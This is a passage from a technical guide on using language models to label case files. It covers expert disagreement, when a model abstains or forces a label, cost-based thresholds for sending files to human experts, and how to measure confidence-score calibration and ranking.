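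In the HealthBench dataset, 186 physicians judged whether chatbot answers to health questions met set criteria, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so the disagreement did not come from a few strict or lenient graders. About 82% of the variation was either specific to the case or random, and the data can't separate the two well because most cases had only two graders.

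Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). That is a good reason to look for the missing information before deciding how to record a disagreement. Finding it won't remove most disagreements, though, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variance. The researchers' best model for predicting disagreement from features such as length and wording scored only 0.58, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

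### When both labels are correct

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that rate the output of other AI systems. It describes rating indeterminacy, in which an item supports both labels because the record lacks context or the definition is incomplete. The same problem arises when a model labels case files.

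Most annotation uses forced choice, where the expert must pick one label. The alternative is a response set, which contains every label the expert considers reasonable. A yes/no variable has three possible response sets: only "Yes", only "No", or both. If $\theta_Y$, $\theta_N$ and $\theta_{YN}$ are the shares of experts who hold each of them for a given file, the forced labels follow from a translation matrix:

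$$\begin{pmatrix} O_Y \\ O_N \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_Y \\ \theta_N \\ \theta_{YN} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $O_Y$ and $O_N$ are the shares who enter "Yes" and "No" when they have to choose, and $f$ is the chance that someone who accepts both enters "Yes". The matrix loses information. With $f = 0.5$, three quite different groups of experts produce the same forced labels:

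| Accept only "Yes" | Accept only "No" | Accept both | Enter "Yes" if forced | Find "Yes" acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| 25% | 15% | 60% | 55% | 85% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced labels determine the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has an answer option for every possible response set. A yes/no variable therefore needs a third option, such as "Maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. An existing "Unknown" code usually won't work, because abstractors use it for files that lack evidence, and the project could no longer tell these files from ones where both labels are reasonable.

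Forced labels can also make a team choose the wrong model. Suppose an expert and a model interpret every file identically, and both would accept either label on 20% of files. When forced to choose on those files, the expert always enters "No" and the model always enters "Yes", so their measured agreement is 80%. A second model mislabels one in ten of the clear files but, like the expert, always enters "No" on the rest. Its measured agreement is 92%, so the team chooses it even though it makes more errors on the clear files.

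Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, choosing a model by its agreement with forced labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the toxicity task and Mistral Small seventh when judged by forced labels. Judged by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions about which texts to filter out were 30% less consistent with human decisions. On one textual inference task, the two methods picked the same model.

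This was partly because the models broke ties differently. The researchers queried each model ten times per item with both kinds of prompt and estimated how often a model that gave the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimate ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

The researchers simulated the human response sets because the datasets contained only forced human labels. They assumed that people's tie-breaking fell within the range measured in the models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how badly selection can go under plausible assumptions, and a project would have to measure its own experts to learn its actual loss. In the simulations, 100 items with both a forced label and a response set were enough to estimate the translation matrix and choose models almost as well as if the matrix were fully known. This is modest extra work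 for a team that already has thousands of forced labels.

The method also assumes that experts who hold the same response set break ties in the same way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since the annotators it studied used the labels in different proportions. A project with only three or four experts could estimate the matrix separately for each. Response sets needn't take longer to collect. In the notes to their code, Guerdan and colleagues suggest that accepting both labels may be easier than agonizing over a yes/no choice, though long lists of options may take more thought.

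### What a project can record

| Entry in the record | Main cost |
|---|---|
| One forced label | Hides the split, and lets the labeller's tie-breaking habit into the data |
| Abstention | Leaves a gap, or uses expert time |
| Every admissible label | Turns counts into ranges, and needs software that accepts more than one value |
| A distribution over labels | Needs many experts per file |
| A panel's decision | Takes several experts and a discussion, and loses the split unless someone keeps the votes |

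A distribution of expert labels holds the most information and is the most expensive to collect. If the wider population of experts is evenly divided over a file, the share of "Yes" among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so a 3–2 vote is little different as evidence from a 2–3 vote. With 25 experts the standard error is still 10 points. Paying 25 experts to label each file is affordable for a small reference set but hardly for 10,000 case files.

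Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can estimate the distribution of annotators' labels. They used models of 8 to 671 billion parameters and five datasets covering hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They either asked a model what share of annotators would say "Yes", or asked it for a label ten times and counted the answers. Asking for the share tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 comparisons. Repeated sampling usually predicted the majority label better, so a team that picks its method for accuracy may pick the one that is worse at detecting disagreement.

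The best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were only 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the dataset. On the items that divided annotators most evenly, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gave estimates of the share of "Yes" labels that were off by about 25 points on average. A constant guess of 50% would have been off by at most 17 points on those items, though it would do badly wherever annotators agree. The researchers read a sample of these models' reasoning, and most of it relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Small models trained on thousands of human labels predicted disagreement better on four of the five datasets.

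Those large models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the 2026 work is not especially encouraging. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the gap its title describes. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that in content moderation, larger models were more confident than smaller ones and diverged more from human labels. Every model still became less certain as the annotators disagreed more, so the ordering of files may be useful even if the predicted shares are wrong.

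Disagreement between different models looks like a more practical signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one yes/no variable from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled 100 texts per study using the same instructions. For each text, the researchers set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, the models matched the remaining coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not.

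With yes/no labels, a coder who breaks a tie between two others always belongs to a 2–1 majority. The 66% therefore means that the models matched the majority label on about two thirds of the split texts, compared with the half expected by chance. The models also disagreed with each other more than three times as much on split texts as on unanimous ones. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar pattern with five annotators per item. A model's yes/no ratings scored 0.93 against the human labels where all five agreed, and 0.755 where the top label had only a plurality.

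A team can use this signal to decide which files need a second expert, but it doesn't prove that a flagged file has two correct labels. A difficult file with one right answer would also divide people and models. Experts need a way to record which kind of file they have, and a simple one is to let them decline to label it too. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) combines annotators' "can't solve" answers with their open disagreements into a single ambiguity score, which a team can use to pick files for adjudication.

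### The case for abstaining

Abstention is most valuable when a label has consequences for an identifiable person. If competent caseworkers would split evenly over whether a note describes neglect, the label a family gets depends on which person or model read the file. A model's forced "Yes" looks the same in the database as one that every caseworker would endorse, so nobody who acts on it later can tell that caseworkers would have been evenly split.

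Abstaining helps only if the next reader has something the model lacked, such as more evidence, the authority to settle the matter, or at least a form with room for both labels. Otherwise, sending the file to a single expert who must also pick one label replaces the model's arbitrary choice with the expert's.

Missing evidence is the clearest case for abstention, because someone with access to the full file can look up what was left out of the text given to the model. The HealthBench result suggests that filling such gaps reduces disagreement. If the record doesn't exist, the codebook's "Unknown" code is the right label and the model doesn't need to abstain.

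Nakamura and colleagues raise another objection to forced labels, using the example of a rule that codes every unclear text as zero. Coders who follow it will agree more often, which looks like progress, but the variable may no longer measure the concept the researchers had in mind.

### The case for forcing a label

Sometimes a decision is unavoidable, as when a hotline has to either send someone or not. If the model gives no label and nobody picks up the case, the result is the same as a "No". It is better to write a tie-break rule into the codebook, such as "enter 'Yes' if any reasonable reading of the call involves immediate danger". This makes the task fully specified, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend wherever possible. The people responsible for the service then choose how to resolve doubtful cases, instead of leaving that to the model's default behavior.

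They can also set a minimum share of experts who must find "Yes" acceptable. At 60%, the first group of experts in the table of response sets yields a "No" and the other two yield a "Yes", although all three groups gave identical forced labels.

Forcing is also defensible when nobody acts on individual labels and the project only needs a total. The total still requires a correction. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds that count every ambiguous file first as "No" and then as "Yes". If $N_Y$ of $N$ files are clearly "Yes" and $N_A$ are ambiguous, then

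$$\frac{N_Y}{N} \;\leq\; \text{share of "Yes"} \;\leq\; \frac{N_Y + N_A}{N}$$

To avoid reviewing every file, they use disagreement between models to estimate which files are ambiguous, then correct the estimate by having experts review a random subset. They advise reviewers to mark a file as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative, because marking too many files only widens the range, whereas missing some makes it too narrow. When ambiguity is common, the range may be too wide to be useful. Another option is to keep the model's probability alongside its label, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) does for later statistical analysis.

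On some variables, the expert is no better than the model. In the higher-reliability studies that Nakamura and colleagues examined, the average alpha among the human coders was 0.61, and all but one of the 13 models reached an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. They conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders. This conclusion may not carry over to expert work, because the three coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students who worked without training or discussion from codebooks reconstructed from published articles. Nakamura and colleagues note that trained experts might agree more. A project can apply the argument once it has shown on its own files that two of its experts agree no more often than the model and an expert do.

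A single model also breaks ties more consistently than a dozen offices with their own habits, which makes regions easier to compare. But replacing the model can shift the results. Suppose 20% of files support both labels, and the old model entered "Yes" on 20% of those files while the new one does so on 70%. The reported share of "Yes" rises by 10 percentage points even though the files have not changed.

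### A rule for two variables

These arguments suggest that if evidence is missing but obtainable, the model should abstain until someone has found it. They also suggest that the model should abstain if experts with the full file would still accept either label and the label can trigger action towards a particular person. The record should then keep both labels. If the label is only used in a count, the model can instead apply a written tie-break to every file, provided that experts measure on a random sample how many files support both labels.

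A model might label child-protection files by whether a home visit found signs of neglect. In one file, the visitor notes that the fridge was nearly empty and the children wore dirty clothes. One caseworker sees neglect, while another sees a family that has run out of money three days before payday. A "Yes" could open an investigation and a "No" could close the file on a child in danger, so neither is a safe default. The model should leave the label blank on such files. Two caseworkers then read the file with the school and health records, which may settle the matter. If they still disagree, the database keeps both labels, and a supervisor decides separately whether to visit again. A second visit may be right under either reading, so the supervisor can order one without settling the label.

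A project can force a label for depressed mood in suicide records, using a written tie-break, when the database serves only to produce statistics. Nobody will act on the label in a single file, and sending every contested file to one abstractor would take up expert time and produce an equally arbitrary answer. To measure the disagreement, the project can have two abstractors give a response set, meaning every label they accept, for each file in a random sample of 400. Suppose that, after comparing notes, they accept only "Yes" on 100 files, only "No" on 220, and both labels on 80. The share with a depressed mood then lies between 25% and 45%, with a sampling margin of four or five points at each end.

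A rise from 30% to 38% between two years fits within that range, and could come entirely from a new model or a new tie-break. If the health department needs a more precise figure, it can narrow the definition, for example by counting only files that use one of the manual's listed words. That figure would be easier to reproduce but would miss the man whose wife said he "had not been himself".

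## Pricing errors and expert time

When a file has one right label, the choice between accepting the model's answer and paying an expert to read the file depends on their expected costs. To compare them, a project needs prices for errors and for the expert's time, and a confidence score that can be read as a probability, so that about nine in ten labels scored 0.9 are right. Real scores are often less reliable than this, but the effect of the prices is easier to see if we first assume that they are reliable.

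### Chow's rule

Suppose a right label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$, which is mostly the expert's time. If the model's top label has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$1-p > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1-d$$

Under Chow's rule, if a review costs a fifth as much as an error ($d = 0.2$), the system accepts labels with a probability of at least 0.8 and declines the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. The score only has to put each label on the correct side of 0.8, so mistaking a probability of 0.88 for 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

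*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that abstaining on a yes/no variable only makes sense if $d$, the penalty for sending an item to review as a fraction of the penalty for an error, is below 0.5. The top label has at least an even chance of being right, so the expected penalty for using it is at most half the penalty for an error.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by putting the scoring rule in the prompt and letting them decide when to abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is Chow's rule with $d = 1/(1+\lambda)$. At the highest penalty, that threshold is 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a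 set of very hard academic questions, the models answered nearly every question at every penalty level.

The researchers then applied the formula themselves to each model's stated confidence, and every model's score improved. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This was still below the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining, because its stated confidence was far too high.

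Training can make a model respond to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with the same kind of points as rewards, and they learned to abstain at different rates for different penalties. But models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to any penalty, so a project that changed its penalties might have to retrain its model. Newer models may respond better to penalties stated in a prompt. Applying the penalties outside the model is still simpler, because changing them then only requires changing a threshold.

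### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

People who run annotation projects rarely consider both kinds of error equally bad. For a yes/no variable, let $p$ now be the probability that the right label is "Yes". A miss (an accepted "No" on a file that should be "Yes") costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and a review costs $r$. Assume for now that the expert is always right.

| Decision | Expected cost |
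|---|---|
| Accept "No" | $pM$ |
| Accept "Yes" | $(1-p)F$ |
| Send to an expert | $r$ |

Entering "No" has a lower expected loss than expert review when the probability $p$ of a true "Yes" is below $r/M$, and entering "Yes" does when $p$ is above $1 - r/F$. If the loss is $r = 1$ for a review, $M = 50$ for a miss and $F = 10$ for a false alarm, the system enters "No" below 0.02 and "Yes" above 0.90, and experts read everything in between. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) advise withholding treatment when disease is improbable enough, treating without a test when it is probable enough, and testing only in between.

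A single threshold on the model's confidence can't reproduce this rule. A file with $p = 0.05$ is a "No" with 95% confidence, but it should be reviewed because accepting it costs 2.5 on average and a review costs 1. A "Yes" with only 91% confidence is safe to accept.

Without an expert, the cheapest policy would be to enter "Yes" when the probability that it is correct is above $F/(M+F)$, here one in six, and "No" when it is below. At exactly one in six, either label has an expected cost of 8.3. A review can't save more than that on any file, so at these prices no review is worth more than 8.3.

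Rare labels need particular care. Only about 1.4% of the narratives that Martin and colleagues used for training had a school problem. A model that learned nothing from the text would give every file a probability of 0.014. If a miss counts as 50 reviews, the expected loss from entering "No" is 50 × 0.014 = 0.7 reviews, which is less than the one review needed to check the file, so the rule would enter "No" on every file. If the project finds that unacceptable, it considers a miss worse than 71 reviews and should raise the figure of 50 accordingly.

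Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, used penalties like these to decide which photographs of the bladder a model could classify as benign or malignant. They set the penalty for a missed malignancy at 2, a false alarm at 1 and an abstention at 0.15, for which the formulas give thresholds of 7.5% and 85%. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total penalty on 287 labelled images instead of using the formulas, and arrived at 5% and 85% for GPT-5. A search like this corrects for some of the error in the model's probabilities.

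With those thresholds, GPT-5 labelled 62% of the images and got 98.1% of them right, compared with 86.7% when it had to label every image. The published rates imply a cost per image of about 0.24 for accepting every GPT-5 label, 0.15 for sending every image to a urologist, and about 0.07 for using the two thresholds. For the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest policy was to abstain on every image. The images came from only 23 patients, and the 62% includes the images used to choose the thresholds, so results on new patients could be worse.

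### When the expert can be wrong

Reviews also produce errors. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected cost of the expert's mistakes to the price of a review. If the expert misses a share $e_M$ of the true "Yes" files and raises a false alarm on a share $e_F$ of the true "No" files, a review costs

$$r + p\,e_M M + (1-p)\,e_F F$$

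Setting this equal to the cost of each machine label gives the new thresholds. They agree with the formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013), which allow the cost of a review to depend on the true label:

$$p_{\text{No}} = \frac{r + e_F F}{(1-e_M)M + e_F F}, \qquad p_{\text{Yes}} = 1 - \frac{r + e_M M}{(1-e_F)F + e_M M}$$

With the same prices as before and an expert who makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, the review band narrows quickly:

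| Expert error rate | Enter "No" below | Enter "Yes" above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.900 |
| 4% | 0.029 | 0.741 |
| 10% | 0.043 | 0.571 |
| 20% | 0.071 | 0.389 |

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one because an expert reviewing a file near it might turn a correct "Yes" into a miss, which costs 50. A file with $p = 0.80$ is probably a "Yes". Accepting that label risks only a false alarm, and the expected cost is 2. Sending the file to an expert with a 4% error rate raises the expected cost to 2.7. At an error rate of 44%, the band disappears, and review no longer lowers the expected cost for any file.

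Experts can also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. At the Kentucky Cancer Registry, a single specialist sorts pathology reports quickly, giving priority to not missing a cancer case. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, had other specialists carefully reread 600 reports, half of them labelled as reportable cancers. The reviewers found that only 39.8% were reportable, so they must have overturned at least 61 of the 300 "reportable" labels. An expert who misses only 1% of true cases but wrongly flags 20% of the other reports would give a review band from 0.058 to 0.824. That band starts and ends higher than the one for an expert who errs 4% of the time in both directions.

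A project should measure these error rates on the files the model declines, since an expert who errs on 4% of all files may err far more often on the difficult ones. Singh and colleagues also warn that error rates may rise as reviewers tire, so a larger review band can make each review less reliable.

### Prices, error caps and reading capacity

Many projects never decide how heavily to penalize expert review relative to errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is difficult when the two are measured in different units. Minutes of reading, for example, are hard to weigh against harm to a child. A project can instead cap the error rate among accepted labels, or set coverage by the number of files its experts can read. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, had already considered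 both a penalty for rejection and a fixed rejection rate. Franc and colleagues proved that penalties, error caps and coverage targets all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a label when its expected loss is below a threshold.

Every cap on risk or limit on staffing therefore implies a cost of review relative to the cost of an error. Suppose the model's chance of error is spread evenly over the files, from 0% on the clearest to 50% on the hardest. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, Chow's rule accepts files with a chance of error below 10%. These are 20% of the files, with an average error of 5%. Capping selective risk at 5%, or having enough experts to read 80% of the files, would give the same threshold. If the experts could read only 40%, the threshold would rise to 30%, which is where Chow's rule would set it if a review cost three-tenths as much as an error.

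In the example, a 5% cap on selective risk also allows individual labels with up to a 10% chance of being wrong, because the clearest files lower the average. If no accepted label should have more than a 5% chance of error, the project has to apply the 5% threshold to each label, which would halve the number of files accepted in this example.

An error cap suits data with many users who expect a stated quality. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, report that five state cancer registries required 97% accuracy before they would deploy a model. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that met this requirement on validation data, which lets the model label the most reports. A project that has promised an error limit also needs a margin or a statistical guarantee for new reports.

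Strict limits on errors can greatly reduce coverage. Hanson and Hsu reported that the National Cancer Institute's system could code 23–27% of pathology reports automatically with more than 98% accuracy on all the items it extracts. Hanson (2024) later put the share at about 32%, or roughly 270,000 reports, which left about two thirds for people to code.

A team with limited expert time should have experts review the files where a review saves the most. When misses and false alarms have different costs, these are not the files on which the model is least confident. Suppose a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 10. A file with $p = 0.5$ has an expected cost of 5 if labeled "Yes". A file with $p = 0.17$ has an expected cost of at least 8.3 with either label, so experts should review it first, even though the model is 83% confident that the answer is "No". If time runs out when reviewing the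 next file would save 4, more expert time is worth buying at any price below 4 per file.

Capacity also limits projects that chose their threshold by price. If 500 files arrive each day and the system declines 40%, three experts who each read 60 a day will fall another 20 files behind every day. Singh and colleagues propose loosening the model's error allowance until the experts can keep up. A project can also take its coverage target from an existing system. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* set a threshold to accept 60% of records because an older method left 40% unclassified. For one of its two models, the share of correct "current partner" labels rose from 73% to 91%.

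The Kentucky registry combined a cap with a cost preference. Hands and colleagues chose the model that missed the fewest reportable cancers while flagging under 10% of the non-reportable reports, so that reviewers could handle the volume. They compared three versions on 418,166 reports:

| Weighting in training | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% (about 3,700) | 2.1% (about 5,500) |
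| 15 to 1 | 0.3% (about 460) | 9.7% (about 25,600) |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% (about 310) | 12.8% (about 33,700) |

The registry chose the middle version, which requires about six more reviews than the unweighted model for each reportable cancer report it saves. Moving to the third version would have required roughly 50 more reviews per report saved, though the published rates are rounded and the true figure could be half that or much higher. The registry in effect decided that saving a report was worth more than six reviews but fewer than the third version would have required. It might have chosen differently if it had been asked how many reviews a saved report was worth.

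### Which error rate to limit

An error cap means little until the project says which records it covers. Suppose a model accepts 60% of 10,000 records with a selective risk of 5%. It makes 300 errors on 6,000 records, which is 3% of the whole dataset. If experts err on 4% of the remaining 4,000, they add 160 errors, or 1.6 percentage points. The completed-dataset error is then 4.6%. In general, with coverage $\phi$, selective risk $R$ and expert error rate $e$ on the declined records,

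$$\text{completed-dataset error} = \phi R + (1-\phi)e$$

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted labels, is the figure to limit when someone may act on a single label. The model's errors as a share of the whole dataset can be low even when its labels are very poor. At 10% coverage, a model could be wrong on 30% of the labels it supplies and still mislabel only 3% of the dataset.

Completed-dataset error matters more to someone who will analyse all the records together, and a stricter threshold does not always lower it. At 60% coverage, if experts err on 15% of the declined records, those errors add 6 percentage points to the total, so even perfect accepted labels could not bring it below 5%. Moving a record from an expert to the model lowers the total whenever the model is less likely than the expert to get that record wrong. The project may then do better to accept more machine labels,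 or to pay for a second expert on the hardest records.

Neither rate separates misses from false alarms. At the prices used above, 300 misses cost 15,000 and 300 false alarms cost 3,000, while reviewing the 4,000 declined records costs 4,000. When a label is rare, even a useless model can meet a cap on overall error. A model that always answered "No" on school problems would meet a 3% cap at full coverage. If the true "Yes" files matter to a project, it should limit the share of them that the system misses, as the Kentucky registry did.

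### Who should set the prices

The people who answer for the consequences should decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. They include the agency that acts on the labels or the users of the data and, where possible, the people whose files are being labeled. Engineers can show what effect each penalty would have, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a missed case of neglect is. De Angeli and colleagues took their 3% error limit from a consensus of the state registries. A funder's priorities may also determine some of the penalties. *Cost sensitive hierarchical document classification to triage PubMed abstracts for manual curation* describes a database of immunology research with funding to cover four topics, including allergy and transplantation. The database team set a penalty of 0.2 for confusing two topics outside those four and 1 for confusing two of the four. They wanted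 above all to avoid placing an abstract on a funded topic in a low-priority category, because no person would look at it again.

People often find it easier to compare quantities than to name a price. A manager can instead say how many files an expert should read to prevent one miss. If the answer is 50, the lower threshold is 1/50, or 2%, because an expert who reads 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being a "Yes" would expect to find one.

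The harm assigned to an error should include only the harm that a correct label would have avoided. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected disease has a harm of 95 and a detected one still has a harm of 15, so a miss adds 80. The threshold formula in *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also depends only on such differences. If a child-protection case would go badly even with a correct label, the harm that would have happened anyway should not be counted as harm from a miss.

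When the people involved can't agree on prices, the project can test the whole range they would defend. Suppose a review costs 1, and the proposed prices are 20 to 100 for a miss and 5 to 20 for a false alarm. If the expert is accurate, the lower threshold falls between 0.01 and 0.05 and the upper one between 0.80 and 0.95.

| Probability of "Yes" | What the proposed prices imply |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | "No" at every price |
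| 0.01 to 0.05 | Depends on the price of a miss |
| 0.05 to 0.80 | Review at every price |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Depends on the price of a false alarm |
| Above 0.95 | "Yes" at every price |

The team should then count the files in the two disputed ranges. If there are 200 among 10,000, it can have experts read them all instead of settling the dispute. If there are 4,000, which could easily happen with a rare label because so many files have a low probability, someone with authority over the service has to decide what value to put on a miss. When the team can't establish even a range of values, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) offers a method that sets separate limits on how many positive and negative cases the system declines.

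A team can also calculate the review price at which abstention stops saving money. Singh and colleagues do this by dividing the savings from fewer machine errors by the share of cases reviewed. They tested conventional classifiers, not language models, on 15 datasets covering subjects such as fraud and disease, and priced a miss at 10 and a false alarm at 1. When the classifiers labelled every case, errors cost an average of 0.340 per case. This fell to 0.143 when experts reviewed 38.3% of cases and to 0.021 when they reviewed 71.9%. These figures appear to exclude the cost of review, since reviewing 71.9% of cases would cost more than 0.021 at almost any price.

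On those averages, reviewing 38.3% is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 0.51. Reviewing 71.9% would leave far fewer errors, but each additional review saves only 0.36. If a review costs 0.45, the project should therefore stop at 38.3%.

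## Getting a usable confidence score

Chow's rule and the two-threshold rule for misses and false alarms both need a score that works as a probability, which language models rarely provide. A project with expert labels for some of its own files can instead set the threshold by checking which scores the errors receive. The score then only has to be higher for correct labels than for wrong ones.

### Calibration and ranking

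The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts labels into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model labels 600 files with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, then labels 400 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

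AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score ranks labels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the ten-file example, where the errors ranked 7th, 9th and 10th, there are 21 pairs of a right and a wrong label. The score puts 20 of them in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.95.

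The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the ten files it is 0.079, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ranking and an expected 0.30 for a random one. AURC also rises when the model makes more errors, even if the ranking is equally good. It is therefore suited to comparing whole systems, while AUROC measures only how well the confidence score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones.

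A well-calibrated score can be useless for choosing files. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time. If every answer gets a score of 0.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Scoring every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 gives an ECE of 0.25, even though a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly.

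Good overall calibration can hide errors on rare labels. If a model enters "No" for school problems on every file with 98.6% confidence, and "No" is correct for 98.6% of files, its calibration is perfect. But no threshold can find the cases it missed, because every file has the same confidence. A pooled figure can also hide bad "Yes" labels. Suppose a model enters "Yes" on 5% of files with 90% confidence but is right on only half of them, and enters "No" on the rest with 98% confidence and 98% accuracy. Its expected calibration error is only 0.02. A team should compute the error separately for "Yes" and "No".

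Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled files. For a yes/no variable with $T = 3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.68. The order of the files stays the same, so AUROC does too. Rescaling can't repair the ranking, because two files that both scored 0.95 get the same new score even if only one has the wrong label. It therefore makes sense to choose a score for its ranking, then calibrate it if the project sets its thresholds by price.

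### Five scores on the same labels

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, which tested 27 confidence methods for medical consultation (2026), sorts them into three families. Some read the probabilities of tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Others compare repeated answers, and the rest ask the model how confident it is. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared all three on five text-classification datasets, with labels for topics, sentiment, customer requests and fact-checks. These are averages over nine open models:

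| Score | How to obtain it | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Read the probability of the label's tokens | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Self-verification | Ask whether the label is right, and read the probability of "True" | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage | Ask for a percentage after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated in words | Ask for one of five phrases, from "not at all" to "completely" confident | 0.636 | 0.150 |
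| Repeated sampling | Ask ten times and take the share of the commonest label | 0.569 | 0.254 |

A team that chose a confidence score by ECE would pick the five phrases, which are much worse than label probability at ranking errors. The order in the table is not universal, though. The models labelled without first reasoning in writing, none had much more than 30 billion parameters, and the texts were mostly shorter and plainer than a case file.

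### Label probability

Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a yes/no variable, a program reads two of them at the point where the label begins:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The raw probability of a label can be a poor confidence score. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, ranked labels from least to most confident and measured how quickly a reviewer working up the list would find the errors. Random order would score about 50, and higher is better. When GPT-4o labelled political ideology, the raw probability of its top label scored 42.4, while the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two labels scored 63.3. This is probably because the raw probability also falls when the model gives more probability to starting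 with some other word, such as "Answer", which has no bearing on whether the label is right.

When labels begin with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do, the first token's probability cannot distinguish them, so the program has to combine the probabilities of all the tokens in each label. Cook and Song found that it can skip every token where only one continuation is possible. This cut the computing steps by 88–96% on the three largest label sets and barely changed the AUROC. Replacing the labels with single letters was faster still, but lowered accuracy by three to six points on average. Numeric codes such as 0 and 1 may have a similar effect. A team can avoid this by asking the model for words and converting them to codes afterwards.

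The same label can also receive very different probabilities depending on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to factual questions the same and changed only the prompt used to read each answer's probability. The probability's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt decided which method looked better. An engineer should read the probability during the call that produces the label rather than in a second call with a shorter prompt.

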